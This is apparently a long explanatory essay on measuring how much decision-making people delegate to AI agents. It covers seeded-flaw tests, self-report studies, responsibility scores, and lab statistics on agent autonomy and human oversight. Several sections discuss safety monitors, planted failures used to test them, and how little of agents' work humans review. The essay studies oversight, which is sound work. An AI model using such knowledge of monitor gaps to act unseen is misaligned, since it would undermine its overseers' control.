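Ana and Ben both override 10% of proposals, but Ben does no better than someone who rejects proposals at random. Cleo rejects less than half as many as Ben but does much better. Telling Cleo to be more suspicious might help her, but Ben needs better information or more time.

This calculation is difficult because somebody has to know which proposals were bad. Dana may find out about a wrong refund within days, but she may never learn that a rival supplier would have been better.

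### Planting mistakes on purpose

A seeded-flaw test avoids this problem by mixing known bad proposals in with the real ones. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies use such tests on the people who approve their most important decisions, and report how many of the planted proposals those people reject. They also suggest planting flaws throughout the work of AI agents and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

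There are precedents for testing people on cases with known answers. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fake weapons to airport staff's X-ray screens while they check real bags, and records how many they spot. US clinical laboratories have to process samples whose known results are withheld from staff.

In Dana's shop, a test might go like this:

1. Dana's bookkeeper writes 20 flawed proposals, because Dana can't surprise herself. One might be a refund for goods that never came back, and another a stock order from a supplier that doesn't exist.
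2. The proposals have to look like the AI's normal work and arrive at irregular times over several months.
3. The bookkeeper sets up a block so that nothing happens if Dana approves one.
4. Dana reviews proposals as usual and gives a reason whenever she rejects one. If she rejects the fake supplier's order because she dislikes the colour of the goods, she hasn't found the flaw.
5. The bookkeeper reveals the planted proposals and counts how many she caught. She also counts how many good proposals Dana rejected, because someone who rejected everything would catch every flaw.

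If Dana catches 12 of the 20, her catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 78%. Last month she overrode two decisions, 5% of those she reviewed. If both overrides were correct and she notices only 60% of mistakes, the real share of bad decisions is nearer 8%, and there may be about 77 among the 929 she didn't read, rather than the 46 that a 5% rate would imply. Because she reads only 4.1% of decisions, she would catch only about 2.5% of all the AI's mistakes.

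AI companies face a more extreme version of that last problem, because humans there review only a tiny fraction of what the agents do. A flaw planted at random would almost never reach a person, so the result would mostly measure the AI monitors, and the companies would have to test the human reviewers separately. Apollo has planted failures in records of agents' work to test the monitoring software at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has yet published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

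The main limitation is that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think these tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in practice. Planting many flaws can also make people more alert because there is more to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in simulated baggage images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the bookkeeper plants one flaw in every ten proposals and the AI makes one real mistake in a hundred, the test will overstate how well Dana catches real mistakes. Planting flaws as rarely as real mistakes occur would be more realistic, but collecting 20 results would then take 2,000 reviewed proposals, more than four years of reading at her current pace.

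Seeded flaws also only test for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. The analysts in the coin-flip experiment could have passed such a test and still let the agent choose their methods, because neither option was wrong. To measure that kind of influence, Dana could use the same design. When two suppliers are about equally good, she could have the software randomly choose which one the AI recommends, without telling her, and check after a few dozen orders how often she followed the recommendation. If she was using her own judgement, she should have agreed about half the time.

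## Can people say how much they have delegated?

Asking Dana how much she has delegated takes a minute, whereas planting flaws and randomising recommendations takes months. She would have to answer from memory, though, and people remember little about decisions that somebody else made for them. She may recall the two she reversed last month, but she would have to guess at the 929 she never saw, perhaps from how busy the shop felt.

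People may also overlook delegation that continues by default. Dana's permission for stock orders lasts until she cancels it, so she effectively renews it each month she leaves it in place. This won't feel like a choice, because she did nothing. If asked in a survey what she handed over to AI last month, she could honestly answer "nothing", although the AI placed half of her stock orders.

Her answer would also depend on how the survey divides the question. The best-known example of this comes from research on food.

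### Fourteen food decisions, or 227

Wansink and Sobal (2007), in *Mindless Eating*, asked 154 people how many decisions about food and drink they made in a day. The average answer was 14.4. They then asked how many decisions people made about when, what, how much, where and with whom they ate at a typical meal, and asked similar questions about snacks and drinks. They multiplied these answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks each person had in a day, which gave an average total of 226.7. Wansink and Sobal interpreted the difference of about 212 as decisions people make without noticing.

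The claim that people make 200 "mindless" food decisions a day became popular with journalists, and almost 500 academic papers cite Wansink's study. But Claassen, Mata and Hertwig (2025), in *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions*, argue that its method could not have shown this. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* (2025), they attribute the high number to the subadditivity effect, in which people give a higher total when they judge the parts of something separately than when they judge the whole. The number is therefore no evidence that people overlook 212 decisions. Wansink later lost his academic post and had 18 articles retracted, but this study is not among them, and the critics question its method, not whether it was done honestly.

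In an interview, Almudena Claassen of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development adds that the original study never clearly defined a food decision and that nobody has tried to replicate it. She was tempted to look for a better number, but concluded that any number would be arbitrary without a definition, much as a count of Dana's replies would be.

The critique seems right about the gap, but it doesn't show that 14 is the correct answer. Detailed questions may also help people remember things they would agree were decisions. Wansink and Sobal note in an early draft that people tend to leave out decisions to start or stop eating. Someone who looks at a vending machine and walks away may not count that as a decision, much as Dana wouldn't count leaving a permission in place.

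The same draft contains a second study that is arguably closer to delegation, because it concerns influences that people don't notice. It pooled field experiments with 749 people, about half of whom got a larger bowl, spoon or similar prompt to eat more. Those people ate 31% more on average, but only 8% thought they had eaten more than usual. When the researchers explained the effect, 52% still denied having eaten more, and only 2% blamed the bowl or spoon. Some of those who denied it may have been right, since an average increase doesn't mean that everyone ate more, and Wansink's record is a reason for caution. Still, the result resembles that of the coin-flip experiment at Anthropic, where few analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

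Subadditivity is especially awkward for surveys about AI because a share has two parts, and the questions can divide one more finely than the other. Suppose Dana answers three versions of a survey (all the numbers are invented).

| How the survey asks | Her estimate for the AI | Her estimate for herself | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question about each | 600 | 60 | 91% |
| Separate questions about the AI's replies, refunds and orders, one about her own decisions | 900 | 60 | 94% |
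| One question about the AI, separate questions about her prices, products, suppliers, staff and advertising | 600 | 200 | 75% |

A survey designer could deliberately produce a high or low figure without asking anything misleading. The safest approach is to divide the decisions people delegate and the decisions they keep into equally fine categories, and to publish the questions with the result.

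### Self-reports checked against logs

Researchers have often compared people's reports of their phone and social media use with software logs. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 such studies with about 52,000 participants. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People's reports therefore explained only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

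The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in the other 23, so we can't fix self-reports by adding a standard correction.

Parry and colleagues explain that people find it hardest to recall behaviour that is frequent and mixed in with the rest of their lives. People often use media in many brief interactions while doing something else. Delegation to an agent fits that description even better, because the person may not be present while the agent works. Logs have flaws too, since some count background activity as use.

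Whether people guess too high or too low may depend on what they are estimating. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' answers with data from their accounts. About 60% were roughly right about how long they spent on the app, and nearly all of the others guessed too high. For how often they used it, 74% were roughly right, but about two thirds of the others guessed too low. The number of decisions a person delegates is also a frequency, so people may be more likely to underestimate it. This is weak evidence about AI agents, though, because people open TikTok themselves, while an agent can work when they are asleep.

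Two studies from 2026 make similar comparisons for AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked 211 undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in 35 minutes. About half could use AI. The researchers kept the logs of the ChatGPT accounts they provided and compared those logs with what the students said they had used AI for.

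| Use of AI | Students who reported it | Students whose logs showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 46% | 56% |
| Drafting text | 17% | 29% |
| Editing text | 14% | 23% |

The students reported fairly accurately whether they had used AI at all. But the share who reported using it for drafting or editing was about 40% lower than the logs showed, compared with 18% lower for explanations. The gap was larger where the AI did more of the writing. The students were allowed to use AI, so they had less reason to hide it than students usually do. Part of the gap may come from how the logs were classified, because an AI model sorted them and a student who asked for one better sentence might not call that drafting.

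Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on simple tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist. One group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, and another did the tasks with a chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, while the second used it for 47%. The gap was wider on the easier versions, at 20% against 38%. For five tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of 2.3% of the first group chose AI, but between 21% and 54% of the second group used it.

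The two groups were different people, so the study can't show that any individual misjudged their own habits. A stated preference is also not quite a prediction of behaviour, and a chatbot on the screen is tempting. But the result suggests that a sincere "I wouldn't use AI for that" is a poor guide to what someone will do.

Using AI may also lead people to use it more. In another of the studies, people who had to do two tasks with AI then chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. The experiment covered only a single session, but if something similar happens over months, an estimate that was right in January could be too low by June.

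None of these studies measures delegated decisions. A student who asks AI for a draft and rewrites every line has used it a lot but may have delegated little, while Dana can delegate hundreds of replies without opening a chat window. Researchers do not seem to have asked people how many decisions an AI had made for them and then checked the answers against a record. *Beyond Training* (2025) found that workers using the AI assistant Copilot often felt they underused it, but left the comparison with usage data to future research.

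### People also misjudge what AI does for them

People also misjudge how AI affects the time their work takes, which should be easier to judge than decisions they never saw. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI and others without. AI slowed them down by 19%, as Yu and colleagues recount. The developers had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

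The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is out of date as evidence of what AI can do. METR's 2026 follow-up pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. That reluctance also makes self-estimates harder, because people who never work without AI have no recent unaided work to compare with.

Yu and colleagues found a similar error on their simple tasks. People expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds on average, and on the easier versions it slowed them down by 10 seconds. They accurately predicted how long they would take alone, and the error came from expecting the tasks to take half as long with AI as they did.

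People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than students without it on a test straight afterwards, but rated their own knowledge no higher.

### Measuring a person's share from her choices

A principal who can't count delegated decisions might still have a sense of how much she contributes. To test that, researchers need a measure of her actual contribution. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer one based on entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. If an outcome has possible values with probabilities p, its entropy is

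H = −sum of (p × log₂ p)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and something that always turns out the same way has an entropy of 0. If Y is the AI's output and Z is what finally happens, then

human responsibility = H(Z given Y) ÷ H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the AI's recommendation. The person adds nothing and scores 0 if we can predict the outcome exactly from the recommendation, and she scores 1 if the recommendation doesn't help us predict it at all.

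Suppose an AI recommends "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and a user departs from it 5% of the time in either direction. The outcomes are still half yes and half no, so H(Z) is 1. Once we know the recommendation, the outcome matches it with probability 0.95, so

H(Z given Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

Her responsibility is therefore 0.29. The same calculation for other users gives:

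| How often the user departs from the AI | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The last row makes sense because anyone who knew the AI's recommendation could predict exactly what a user who always did the opposite would choose.

The score is not the share of decisions a person settled herself, and it can be much higher. Someone who followed the AI on 90% of matters and chose at random on the rest would depart from it 5% of the time. Doubling that rate gives the 10% of matters she settled herself, but her score is 0.29. The analysts in the coin-flip experiment departed from the agent 14% of the time, so the same doubling gives 28%, while their score is about 0.58 if their choices were otherwise evenly split.

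The responsibility score also depends on how lopsided the AI's recommendations are. If the AI says "approve" 90% of the time and the user still departs from it 5% of the time, her responsibility rises from 0.29 to 0.49, because the outcome was less uncertain to begin with. So we shouldn't compare scores between refunds that the AI nearly always approves and orders that it splits evenly between two suppliers.

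The most serious objection is that random noise raises the score. The model assumes no noise inside the system, so any variation that the AI's output doesn't explain counts as the person's. A tired user who clicks the wrong button 5% of the time scores the same 0.29 as one who rejects the 5% of proposals that are bad. Like the override rate, the score also can't distinguish a careful user who rightly accepts everything from one who accepts everything without looking, since both score 0.

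Douer and Meyer also assume that the person and the AI behave the same way throughout. Gradual delegation breaks that assumption, so a principal would have to calculate the score separately for each period. In their example of an autonomous weapon, the model treats an operator who has to authorise each attack the same as one who can only stop it, because a perfectly rational operator would make the same choice either way. Real people often leave defaults alone, so the second operator may well stop fewer attacks than the first would refuse to authorise.

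### Can people feel their own share?

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), participants in two laboratory experiments sorted items into two categories with help from systems of different quality. The researchers compared the responsibility the model predicted for an ideal user, the responsibility calculated from what participants did, and participants' own ratings of how much they had contributed.

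The model's predictions correlated strongly with both behaviour and ratings. The predictions were systematically wrong only for people who were bad at the task and had a much better system to help them. These people relied on the system less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

This is the best evidence that people can tell how much they matter to a decision. But a high correlation shows only that people's ratings rose and fell with their contribution, so the ratings could still all have been too high. The task also made self-assessment easy, because participants saw every case and every recommendation, whereas Dana sees only 4% of her AI's decisions. The analysts in the coin-flip experiment saw the agent's arguments but had no separate recommendation to compare with their own first view. We expect people to judge their share best when they decide case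 by case with the AI's advice clearly labelled, but people who work this way have also delegated least.

### Reasons to give a wrong answer

Even people who know how much they have delegated may not say so. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies survey their researchers on how far AI is involved in major decisions, but warn that researchers may understate it to protect their reputations. A manager who approved a costly training run on an AI's advice probably won't want to admit that she barely considered the alternatives.

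Companies can instead have an incentive to overstate how much they delegate. Chan and colleagues expect that some would publish impressive productivity gains to help with marketing and recruiting. A company that sells AI agents also benefits when its staff seem to delegate a lot of work to them, at least until customers or regulators ask who is in charge.

Survey results can also drift even when staff answer honestly. Chan and colleagues note that people may overrate a tool while it is new, then underrate it as they get used to it and expect more. People may also stop reporting a task once AI has taken it over, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. This is especially bad for measuring delegation, since the tasks people have handed over most completely are the most likely to go unreported.

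Vague questions make these problems worse. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, reported a staff survey that seemed to show a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the company hadn't published the question or said how long respondents spent on it. "Four times more productive" could mean that AI is worth as much to the company as having its staff work four times faster without it. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim if AI leads people to do low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The post's guess for the gain in the first sense was about 1.55 times.

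The question "What share of your decisions does AI make?" is ambiguous. A respondent could take it to mean decisions the AI settled alone, decisions it advised on, or hours of work it saved. Combining two questions in one answer also loses information. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a survey of eleven teams at a software organisation, offered the answer "Yes, and follows it" to a question about the organisation's AI policy, which left no accurate option for someone who knew the policy but ignored it. The paper acknowledges this problem, and also that its 98 records of AI use were not checked against behaviour.

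### Questions that should work better

Nobody seems to have tested which questions give the most accurate answers about delegated decisions. But the research on memory and on food decisions suggests that people answer more accurately when they have to remember less and guess less.

People recall recent, specific episodes more easily than typical months. Claassen suggests specifying the setting, the unit, the period and the decision-maker before asking. For Dana, "How much do you rely on AI for ordering?" could become "Think of the last stock order the shop placed. Who chose the supplier, and which other suppliers did you look at?" One order is little evidence, and a very recent one may be unusual, so it would be better to ask on several randomly chosen days.

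Chan and colleagues propose asking people at the moment of decision, by adding a short form to the sign-off for major steps such as training runs. People would tick what the AI did, for example whether it generated the options they chose from, or made recommendations that they adopted without significant changes. Dana would have had to tick the second box for the contract she signed unread. She could still lie, but she would be unlikely to have forgotten so soon. Adding up the ticks would be a mistake, because a form with more boxes would seem to show more delegation.

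Asking people about a sample of their decisions helps because they tend to remember the unusual ones. Software could pick 20 replies and 10 refunds at random from Dana's log, and add all 18 stock orders and both contracts. Dana would then say whether she knew about each decision, who she thinks settled it, and whether she would have chosen differently. The log can usually confirm the first two answers, but only Dana can supply the third, so people are still worth asking even when the logs are complete. Twenty replies would be too few to reveal rare mistakes, but they would quickly show whether she has any idea what the AI sends to her customers.

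Asking a principal to predict what the log will show before she sees it tests how well she knows what she has delegated. Suppose Dana writes down that the AI decided about 300 replies, 50 refunds and 10 stock orders, then compares her estimates with the log.

| Kind of decision | Dana's guess for the AI | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Customer replies | 300 | 900 |
| Refunds | 50 | 60 |
| Stock orders | 10 | 9 |
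| Total | 360 | 969 |

She knows her stock orders well but has lost track of her replies. Her guess missed almost two thirds of the AI's decisions. Yet if she correctly remembers the 31 decisions she settled herself, her guess gives the AI a count share of 92%, only five points below the true 96.9%. It is therefore better to ask for the counts than for the share.

Dana should predict what the log will show for a month that has already ended. Yu and colleagues used separate groups for predictions and behaviour because people who have stated a preference may then act to match it. If Dana announced on the first of the month that she would handle most refunds herself, she might do so to make her prediction come true. Her first prediction is the most informative, because in later months she will remember what the log showed last time.

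## What have measurements of AI in use found?

In 2026, AI companies began to publish measurements from their records of millions of exchanges between people and agents. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agents it measures and usually has its own model, Claude, classify the records.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sources. One is Anthropic's API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own products. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same piece of work, so the researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls. The other is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, but this is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

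Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' records, so they had Claude judge each API call in its context:

- 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human who had to approve actions.
- 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

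The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. The researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a record may contain a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, which would mean that at least 27% of the calls ran without a human. The figure could also be too low, because a customer's staff may check the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. The measure also doesn't distinguish between a person who weighs every step and one who clicks "approve" without reading.

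The 0.8% is hard to apply to other settings. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and programmers can undo most of what an agent does to their code. Anthropic also sampled individual calls, so an agent that edits files 200 times during one job is 200 times as likely to appear in the sample as an agent that makes a single call to reject an insurance claim. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample reflects the volume of agent activity and not the range of things people use agents for.

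People were less involved in complex tasks, which probably leave the agent more choices. They had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

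Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be acting. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores.

| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records for people who ask for them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
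| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most actions were low-risk, and few groups combined high risk with high autonomy. But the researchers set no fixed criteria for each score, so they advise using the scores only to compare actions. They couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and they suspect that many of the riskiest actions were security tests. To protect privacy, they also left out groups with too few customers, so an unusual and dangerous use of an agent could be missing.

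### Do experienced users still supervise?

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it acts, but users can give it standing permission by switching to automatic approval of everything. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 previous sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A beginner who approves every action rarely needs to stop the agent midway, while an experienced user lets it run and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action.

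This advice suits a company that sells agents, but the argument is plausible. Users accept 93% of approval requests, so the beginners may not have been checking much.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the same figures differently, stressing that experienced users give AI more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are accurate, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran uninterrupted.

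Why users interrupt Claude matters more than how often they do. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%). If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

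The comparison has other weaknesses, some of which Anthropic points out. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect people finding the setting. The curve may also partly reflect which users stayed rather than how individual users changed. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been readier to hand over control from the start.

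Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So interventions can fall because the agent has improved, or rise because the tasks are harder, even if people watch just as closely. Measuring whether users step in at the right moments requires knowing when the agent is going wrong, which seeded flaws make possible.

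The study also measured how long Claude works before it stops. The median turn took about 45 seconds and barely changed, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because this growth didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic thinks it came partly from users learning to trust the agent with more, and that the models could already handle more independence than people gave them. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Turn length is a poor measure of decision authority, because a faster model makes the same decisions in less time.

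### Who decides what to build, and who decides how

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring a count share. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a model listed all meaningful decisions and credited each one to the user or Claude. It also separated planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

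On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it.

Claude's share of all decisions in a session depends on how many are planning decisions and how many are execution decisions. In a session that matches both averages, Claude makes 30% of the planning decisions and 80% of the execution decisions.

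| Planning decisions | Execution decisions | Claude's count share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55% |
| 5 | 20 | 70% |
| 2 | 50 | 78% |

The total gets closer to 80% as the classifier divides the coding work more finely. Reporting planning and execution separately avoids this problem, but it doesn't account for how much each decision matters. An execution decision, such as where a program stores customers' passwords, can matter more than anything in the plan.

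The 70% may also overstate how much people control the planning. When Claude stopped to consult the user in the February study, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). When the user picks one, the transcript shows a human making a planning decision, although Claude wrote the options.

The study also measured how much work people hand over with each message. One message led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Claude took about 8 actions per message where users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Actions per message are much easier to count than decisions, so they could serve as a rough substitute.

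Claude also rated how expert each user seemed in the subject of the task, whether or not they could program. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert. Users rated as more expert handed over more to AI.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per message | 5 | 12 |
| Words Claude wrote per message | 600 | 3,200 |

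Users with more knowledge also got better results. In a comparison of similar tasks and users, 15% of novice sessions ended in verified success, meaning there was hard evidence such as passing tests, against 28% to 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% of users in the other groups.

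This is some evidence that users can hand over a lot without losing control. An expert can settle the important matters in one precise instruction and leave the rest to the agent. But expertise was rated partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session in which Claude keeps correcting the user probably goes worse for other reasons too, so the rating may partly measure success, which weakens the evidence.

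These figures are also relevant to the dispute over interruptions. If new users resemble the novices and experienced users resemble the experts, new users would interrupt 5% of turns at 5 actions per turn, or one action in 100. Experienced users would interrupt 9% of turns at 12 actions per turn, or about one action in 133. The share of turns interrupted could therefore rise with experience while the share of actions interrupted falls. This is only a possibility, because the two studies sorted people differently, one by number of sessions and the other by apparent knowledge of the task.

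People's use of Claude Code changed over the seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while running software grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. These estimates are coarse, but few others have tried to put a monetary value on delegated work across many users. The estimates measure the price of the labour but not the harm a mistake could do. A freelancer might charge very little to change one line in a payment system, but an error in that line could stop a shop from taking any money.

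The study's biggest gap is that it covers only interactive sessions and leaves out agents that run with no person present. Anthropic says these agents make up a substantial share of activity. People have probably handed them the most decision authority.

Anthropic's (2026) Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, covers more than programming. Since January, it has included how much autonomy people give Claude, along with the skills involved, the complexity of the task, how well it went and whether it was for work, study or private life. Claude rates these by answering questions about anonymised transcripts from its chat service and the API. This allows comparisons between very different uses, but autonomy has a narrower meaning in a chat. Someone who asks Claude to choose a holiday still has to book it, whereas an agent may book and pay for it itself.

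### Automation levels inside AI companies

AI companies delegate their own work too, and for a while they mostly reported how much code AI wrote. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

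Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to do better with the six-step scale from AL0 to AL5 in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a US database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 jobs. Its entries are too broad to show what AI researchers do, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems, in six categories and rated how far AI had automated each task.

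| Level | Name | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, for example to look something up |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a human makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a human supervises, corrects and approves |
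| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic applied the scale to itself. Campbell (2026) reported the results on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. As of August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. So more than 64% of the work was at exactly AL3.

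IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, chat messages and documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

Anthropic sensibly reports the share of work at or above a given automation level. The levels only give an order, so averaging them would have the same problem as averaging grades of risk. But a threshold can exaggerate change. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have produced the whole jump from under 1% to 26%.

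Like Dana's count share, the result depends on how finely the list divides the work. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at different times, and it was especially careful with tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe.

Even a perfect list would measure authority only indirectly. At AL4, a human still approves the output, so Claude could lead 26% of the work while humans kept the formal right to make every decision in that work. Pistillo and colleagues say AL4 plausibly means that staff no longer make the detailed decisions on the way to a goal. That seems right, and the AI would then have much of the real authority over those details. But work can be rated AL4 whether or not the person approving the output understands it.

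Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more access than outsiders usually get, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR says much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the assessment found that AI was probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. This finding concerns speed, and a company could speed up a great deal while its staff still made every important choice.

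In September Anthropic said it would have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor its measurements. If the evaluators can rate a sample of tasks themselves, they could at least show how closely Claude's ratings of itself match human ratings.

### How little people review

The same set of measurements covers oversight. In August 2026, Anthropic analysed over a billion decisions by its internal agents. An automated system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Reviewing all the decisions by hand, at one minute each, would have taken more than 8,000 people a full working year. Like a low override rate, a low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the system misses it when they do.

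A second system reads records of finished work. It flags around 100,000 a week for closer examination, and about 50 of those with the highest priority go to a human. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of records, but Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from the company's statement that the system flags one or two in every thousand:

- If it flags two in a thousand, there are 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million records a week, and humans review 50 of them, or 0.0001%.
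- If it flags one in a thousand, there are 100 million records a week, and humans review 0.00005%.

One estimate, inferred from OpenAI's reports, is that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the records of its internal coding agents went to human review. Dana reviewed 4.1% of her AI's decisions, about 40,000 times Anthropic's higher figure.

The comparison is a bit unfair to Anthropic. The figures cover only specialised safety reviews on the company's most-used internal platform, so they leave out engineers who read an agent's code because they need to use it. Software has also already picked out the 50 records that look worst. If it is good at this, reviewing those 50 could catch more serious problems than reviewing thousands of random ones. But people then see almost none of the records that the software rates as harmless, so they can't easily discover what it misses.

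### Why shares of code and agent workdays are running out

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the usual measures of AI's contribution, such as its share of code or the number of days agents work for each human workday, are already saturated or soon will be. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added. That share can rise by at most another ten percentage points, and it might not change at all if Anthropic's managers let Claude choose every research project.

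Agent workdays have no upper limit, but they are becoming less meaningful as a measure because AI can work so fast, and use so much computing power, that a single project can distort the ratio of agent to human workdays. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday in November 2026. To settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics about the flow of fluids, OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, that was 880,000 hours, or 110,000 eight-hour days. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that a person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through the text the agents produced. That project would raise the ratio sharply even if the company hadn't handed over any new kind of decision.

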